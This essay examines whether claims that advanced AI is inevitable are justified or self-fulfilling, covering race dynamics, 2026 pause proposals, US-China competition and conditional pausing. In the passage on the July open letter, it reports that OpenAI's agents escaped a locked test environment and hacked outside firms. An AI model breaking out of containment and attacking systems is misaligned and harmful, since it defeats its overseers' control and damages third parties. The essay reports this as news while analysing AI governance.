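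She notices that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable, yet also as so fragile that strict rules would stall it. The two claims are consistent only if the witnesses meant that somebody would build AI in any case, but that American rules could determine who. It is reasonable to worry about which country leads, but that worry gives senators no reason to think that rules would be useless.

### What the texts can prove

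*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) makes the boldest claim about the effect of such beliefs. It traces the idea that AI must transform society to writers such as the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1983 Vinge declared that a technological "singularity" was coming and that the technical process behind it was "not important". In 1993 he added competition as a cause, arguing that people would do anything to build superintelligent machines first because there was so much to gain.

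Fisher and Severini think the belief is poorly supported. Justifying it requires showing that a machine can be intelligent, that we could recognise its intelligence, that long-term patterns in history will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They also suspect that some of the apparent expert support is circular. In 2014, Bostrom estimated when human-level AI would arrive using surveys in which about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. People who attend conferences on general AI are more likely than most to expect it soon.

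They conclude that the belief that AGI is inevitable reinforces itself, because states and companies that hold it feel immense pressure to be first. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will largely be because "enough powerful competitors" came to believe it was.

But a competitor can feel this pressure without believing that anything is inevitable. Truman asked only whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. A company that puts the chance of AGI at 20% may still race if the prize is large enough and a rival might take it. Fisher and Severini show how a belief in inevitability could drive a race, but they have no example of a company or government that sped up because it had come to see AGI as certain.

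*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Emilio Barkett, 2026) examines two essays from the autumn of 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett finds the same four moves in both. Each writer distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Each presents AGI as the next step in human history. Each acknowledges risks without changing his conclusion, and each describes a future that seems to need companies like his without mentioning their commercial interests.

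Barkett calls the second move "teleological naturalization", meaning that the writer makes the results of particular choices look like where history was always heading. His best example is Altman's phrase "deep learning worked", which reduces years of disputed research and expensive bets to a plain fact. His example from Amodei is weaker because the trend it describes is toward democracy and the rule of law. Amodei wrote that humanity was already moving that way, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI would only speed this up.

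It is also hard to tell from two essays what is typical. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded every sentence of 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. Claims of inevitable progress were part of the dominant story, but the executives' views varied widely and diverged further after ChatGPT appeared. Both he and Barkett state that they do not claim to know how readers reacted.

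Government documents are closer to decisions. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of AI policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that this creates a kind of lock-in, because governments that have invested heavily want returns and those that have made promises have to keep them.

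Yet the four countries went on to regulate AI differently. France and Germany are now subject to the European Union's AI Act, while the United States has no comparable federal law. If governments with the same belief adopt such different rules, the belief alone can't determine much about regulation. It may have more effect on spending, because a government that expects AI to transform its economy has a reason to fund research whether or not it regulates AI.

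In all these studies, real competition could have produced both the talk and the action. If a rival really is six months behind, a chief executive will mention it in speeches and also hurry, and the speeches may have no effect. To separate the effect of the talk from the effect of the competition, researchers need cases where people believed different things about the same competition.

The most direct evidence would be a dated private record. For example, minutes might show that a board rejected a faster schedule, then approved it after hearing about a rival's supposed plans, and gave those plans as the reason. Altman's 2015 email comes close, but it shows him using the claim of inevitability to win support for a project he already wanted. Court cases and retirements will probably make more such records public.

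Researchers could also use accidents of timing. If some senators were briefed on China's AI programme a month before others, researchers could compare the two groups' votes in that month. A case where a company learns that its rival is much further behind than it thought would be even better. If the company then slows down, its belief about the rival was probably driving its pace. If it carries on as before, as the United States did when the missile gap disappeared, other factors were driving its pace.

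### Saying that a slowdown is possible

In 2026 some of the same people began to say publicly that the pace of AI was a choice. If claims of inevitability can affect the pace of a race, these statements might help slow it down.

Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 28 July employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

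The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People could therefore sign even if they disagreed about whether a slowdown was already needed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a treaty to stop development, thought the wording was far too soft for a technology that might destroy civilisation.

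Thezvi reprints a rough estimate of the share of each lab's staff who signed the open letter, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are small, but the signatories include many senior people, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. An engineer who had privately wanted a slower pace could now see that more than a thousand colleagues and competitors wanted at least the option of slowing down.

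The letter's signatories also repeated the usual reason for not slowing down, writing that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A reader at a rival company therefore learned that people elsewhere wanted the option of slowing down together but didn't expect to slow down alone. Axios called this a classic prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, the companies would need an enforceable agreement, whereas in an assurance game, where each company would slow down if it expected the others to, the letter could help by itself.

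The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of an event the week before. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other firm. Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause its training. The day after the letter came out, he told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow AI with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. So OpenAI had begun to change its position before the letter was public. Outsiders may have learned more from the letter than OpenAI did. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, became more optimistic about the chances of a careful approach, largely because of it.

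Amodei went further in September, writing in an essay that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his estimate that "even an extra year or two", if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In January he had called the arrival of powerful AI inevitable. The two statements are compatible because his call to slow down concerns only when it arrives.

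He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so they could check whether it keeps its safety promises. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Without government support, the second could break competition law, because rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products.

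Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also let in evaluators. This is the best evidence that a public statement changed a rival's promises, because the pledge was specific, came soon after Amodei's, and copied his first step. But Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, so the company might have done something similar anyway.

Letting in evaluators doesn't slow anything down, either, but it could let rivals learn from people they trust whether a company had really slowed. Without that, they have little reason to slow down themselves. Agreement in principle can also leave the pace unchanged. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the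 public.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. It had some grounds for this, since Amodei had said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he supported tighter limits on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. His essay gave Chinese companies a reason to speed up, even if it may have reassured American companies that their main rival was willing to slow down.

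In November Amodei followed up with proposed principles for AI legislation, and on the 30th he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model. The July signatories had written as if no company could slow down alone, and one of them had now done so, at least for six weeks. By early December there was no public sign that another developer had slowed in response, but a week is too short to tell. OpenAI had released its new model on 17 November, before the announcement, so that release doesn't show how OpenAI would react.

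## How can a justified claim of inevitability be told from a self-fulfilling one?

An unjustified claim of inevitability can still come true, so waiting to see what happens won't show whether a claim was justified. Six questions help to judge a claim beforehand.

1. What exactly does the speaker call fixed, by what date, and for which actor? Nobody can check "AI will change everything". As an alternative to such statements, boyd (2024), in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, recommends asking how a technology or a law shifts the probabilities of different futures. She also rejects the opposite slogan, that any future is possible, because some are much likelier than others.
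2. Would it still happen if nobody believed it? Imagine that everyone involved woke up thinking the outcome was open, with the same money, skills and rivals as before. An eclipse would still happen, but a run on a sound bank would not.
3. How many independent actors would have to abstain, and could they check on one another? Suppose each has a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all of them do is 81% with two actors, 59% with five and 12% with twenty. Five companies under one regulator count as a single actor if the regulator steps in, and as five if it leaves the decision to them.
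4. What observation would count against the claim? It is best to ask the speaker this in advance. If the answer is "nothing", then nothing that happens can support the claim either.
5. Which of whether, when, in what form and by whom stay open? People often show that one of these is closed and then give advice as if all four were.
6. What does the speaker gain? Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* points out that AI companies make their living from people adopting AI, so they have an obvious interest in its seeming inevitable. People who want to slow down have interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but he notes that Amodei called for a slower pace while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. An interest is a reason to check a claim, and doesn't refute it. Surgeons earn money from operations,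 and some patients do need one.

### A published model

The claim that nobody can recall a published open-weight model does well on these questions. People have already copied the files, and those copies would still exist even if everyone wrongly believed that recall was easy. To undo the release, every holder would have to delete their copy, and nobody could check that they had. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with every safeguard deliberately removed.

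The claim that a widely downloaded model can't be withdrawn would be weakened if nobody could find a copy of such a model any more. A company that publishes weights can use this claim to argue that rules now come too late, and a company that sells access to a closed model can use it to argue that open models are a permanent danger. Neither company's interest affects whether the copies exist.

How easily people can use the model is still undecided. Tech Policy Press argues that ordinary users need a hosting platform or a cloud company's computers, and that an American ban could cover both. The model would still be available underground and abroad, but few businesses would want it. So the claim of inevitability is justified, and its truth doesn't depend on people believing it, but it isn't a reason to publish the next model.

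### AI that surpasses people at most work

The claim "Someone will eventually build AI that surpasses people at most work" is vague. "Most work" could mean most office tasks or most paid jobs, including plumbing, and "eventually" sets no deadline, so no observation could count against the claim. A testable version is that by 2050 some organisation will have a system that does most paid jobs better and more cheaply than people do.

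If nobody thought the system was bound to arrive, companies would still improve their AI, because each improvement sells. But investors who now pay for enormous data centres because they are sure it will arrive would spend less, and it would arrive later. The belief therefore probably affects when the system arrives more than whether it does.

The number of actors who would have to abstain depends on where governments intervene. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which some of them defend in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Governments would stop the production of chips that can train new frontier models and allow only chips that run approved existing models, while older chips gradually went out of use. To train a model well beyond today's best, a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months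 or years, and would have to convince the world that the chips were only serving customers. The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training methods improve.

If the researchers are right, the arrival of such a system by 2035 isn't inevitable. But it could still arrive after a ten-year pause, and a permanent pause would need every later government to maintain it. Borretti, in *On Inevitability*, objects that the trends people cite for superintelligence would also support very different futures, such as uploading human minds to computers. That is a good reply to someone who relies on trends alone, but it doesn't answer the argument that many organisations would profit from automating work.

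AI companies gain from repeating this claim, but many people who dread the outcome also expect it, so self-interest can't fully explain the belief. The claim is a reasonable forecast and more likely right than wrong. Calling the outcome inevitable goes too far, because a joint halt is possible, and the date, form and builder are still open.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the claim about China bluntly in September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If China pulled ahead, he added, "nothing else matters". A week later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge, according to Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026).

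"Can't" is the wrong word, since American companies did slow down in 2026. Bessent presumably means that slowing down isn't worth it because China would take the lead. Whether that would happen depends on how long the slowdown lasts, how far behind China is, and how much of China's progress depends on America's.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to measure that dependence. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. But the top American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The article attributes most of the difference to the advantages of following closely. Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of American ones (distillation) and buy training data more cheaply a few months after the leaders did.

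Suppose China is seven months behind America, and America halves its speed for a year. If China continues at full speed, it gains six months and America's lead shrinks to one month. But if half of China's progress comes from following America, and that half of its progress also halves, China gains only three months and America keeps a four-month lead.

ChinaTalk concludes that America could probably regulate on its own without losing its lead. If American companies only waited longer before releasing new models, the gap might hardly change, because Chinese companies would also wait longer for models to copy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* agrees, and adds that there would be less worth stealing for Chinese companies.

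These estimates rest on thin evidence, and American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new protections have cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. If that reduction lasts, an American slowdown will slow China less than ChinaTalk expects, though China should also fall further behind in the meantime.

The prediction that China won't pause is harder to judge, because nobody has made China an offer that would test it. When Amodei called for a slowdown, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that all parties should work together on AI, which committed China to nothing. In the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), the policy analyst Lizzi Lee asks what cooperation would look like if America wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power. A fair test would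 be an offer that both countries slow down under inspection. If China refused, or accepted and cheated, Bessent would have good evidence for the prediction. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and thinks America must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal.

Only two governments would have to agree at first, but they may not be able to check on each other. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government, calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also says that today's technology can't confirm with confidence that China has stopped. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Harris predicts that the two presidents will deal with each other directly after an AI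 accident that kills many people. The researchers who proposed the hardwired pause are more confident that inspectors could spot large-scale cheating. So far the two governments have agreed on much less, and their November understanding that people should take part in military decisions did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

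The claim that China won't pause can also help make itself true. American officials who are sure of it have no reason to offer a pause and strong reason to keep restricting chips. Chinese officials then see a rival trying to win, and have more reason to hurry. The Chinese experts Qi quotes in the state-run Global Times already treat American calls to slow down and to press on as one plan to contain China. American officials who oppose regulation gain from saying that China won't pause, and China gains from looking cooperative, so neither government's statements are good evidence of whether China would pause.

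The claim as Bessent stated it is unjustified and may be partly self-fulfilling. It is justified to make the narrower claim that China would probably take the lead if America alone stopped for years. But this narrower claim is not an argument against a short slowdown, a delay in releases or a joint pause.

### Acting before anyone knows

People usually have to act before they know whether an outcome is still open. Let *q* be the chance that it is open, *s* the chance that an effort to change it succeeds if it is, *B* the benefit of success and *C* the cost of the effort. The effort is worthwhile if

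q × s × B > C

*B* covers only what the effort changes. If success means a delay of two years, *B* is the value of those two years.

Suppose *q* is 0.2, *s* is 0.1 and *B* is 100. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2, which justifies spending 1 on the effort but not 5. Someone who thinks that the outcome is probably settled, and that the effort would probably fail even if it weren't, can still have good reason to try if the effort takes few resources.

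The chance of success, *s*, depends partly on what people believe about it, because fewer people join an effort they think is hopeless. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* compares the usual advice about new technology to telling the public to sleep like Rip Van Winkle until the experts wake them. It warns that people who ought to help decide how schools and clinics use technology will stop bothering to. If enough people give up to lower *s* from 0.1 to 0.04, the expected benefit falls from 2 to 0.8. The effort is then not worthwhile even at a cost of 1, although the outcome is as likely to be open as before. Each person who stays out has calculated correctly, but the effort fails because so many of them do.

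A company that holds back alone can lose a lot. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that with every week a company delays, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

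### Holding back if others do

OpenAI's rule lets one company's carelessness spread to another. A conditional commitment can also spread restraint, if a company promises to hold back when its rivals do and someone can check that they have. The company then takes most of the loss only when its rivals do too. Suppose it loses 0.5 from inspections and would lose a further 2 by holding back alongside the others, and there is a one-in-five chance that they join. The expected loss is 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9, compared with perhaps 5 for holding back alone. If the expected benefit is still 2, the conditional promise is worth making even though halting alone is not.

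David Krueger, an AI researcher who gave the keynote speech at recent protests for a pause, wants the heads of the AI companies to agree to a conditional pause first, followed by America and China, and then the rest of the world. No step requires America to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes his plan and then imagines an opponent who again objects to a unilateral pause.

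*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a more detailed scheme for companies. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models once they are notified. They all resume when they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. According to Lawfare, a company that decides on its own to pause runs little risk under American competition law, because the main offence requires an agreement, but the risk varies with how firmly the scheme commits its members. Companies may therefore need the government's permission for the most binding versions, which their rivals would trust most.

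Asking about a conditional pause can also reveal what someone objects to. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Infeasible means that *q* or *s* is very small, and undesirable means that *B* is small or negative. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. Only the worry about authoritarian states would disappear if everyone paused. Thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would, he has a reason to help make one feasible, and if not, China is not his main objection. He said in January that he would prefer a joint pause, but that doesn't settle the question because he might have meant a short one.

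Conditional promises to hold back have their own weaknesses. A company that expects its rivals to refuse can get credit for a promise it doesn't expect to have to keep. Letting in inspectors beforehand is better evidence that it means what it says. If every company promises to hold back only if all the others do, a single refusal releases them all. A promise to hold back once three of four main rivals do would be harder to block, though the fourth might then take the lead.

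### Two mistakes

Someone who treats an open outcome as closed loses a chance to change it, while trying to change a closed outcome wastes effort. The table compares these mistakes using the earlier numbers, in which an effort to change an open outcome brings 10 on average, minus its cost.

| | Effort costs 1 | Effort costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from giving up if the outcome is open | 9 | 5 |
| That loss times the 20% chance that it is open | 1.8 | 1 |
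| Loss from trying if the outcome is closed | 1 | 5 |
| That loss times the 80% chance that it is closed | 0.8 | 4 |

When trying takes little effort, wrongly giving up is a worse mistake than trying in vain. The reverse is true when trying takes a lot of effort.

The best reason to fear giving up on preventing a technology is that nobody may ever find out if it was a mistake. The technology arrives as predicted, and everyone concludes that it was always going to. People who try to prevent it and fail at least learn something, such as which inspections don't work, and they can stop when the evidence suggests they won't succeed.

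The best argument against trying restraint is that it can do harm. If China won't stop, the United States may permanently lose its lead by holding back for years. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a rival can sign an agreement and cheat on a huge scale. Restraint can also come too early. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If a country wastes its first pause this way, voters may not support a second.

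Whether giving up or trying is the worse mistake therefore depends on the action. For conditional offers, inspections and talks, giving up is worse, because a country loses little by trying them and can abandon them if they fail. For a long halt by one country, trying is worse unless there is good evidence that its rivals would follow.

### Preparing for arrival while working to delay it

A government can prepare for advanced AI while also trying to delay it, and some of the work serves both purposes. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues collect measures that they think are worth taking whether or not a slowdown is possible. One of them, in the version published by the Institute for Progress, is that the US government should use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways of checking an agreement. The institute calls this creating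 "option value", because it keeps a choice open without committing the government to it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly describes countries first building the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, which they may later use to stop frontier development.

Other preparations conflict with delay. The institute also wants Congress to make sure companies can build data centres in America. If AI is coming anyway, this would help the country keep its lead, but with each new data centre, more people would lose money from a halt.
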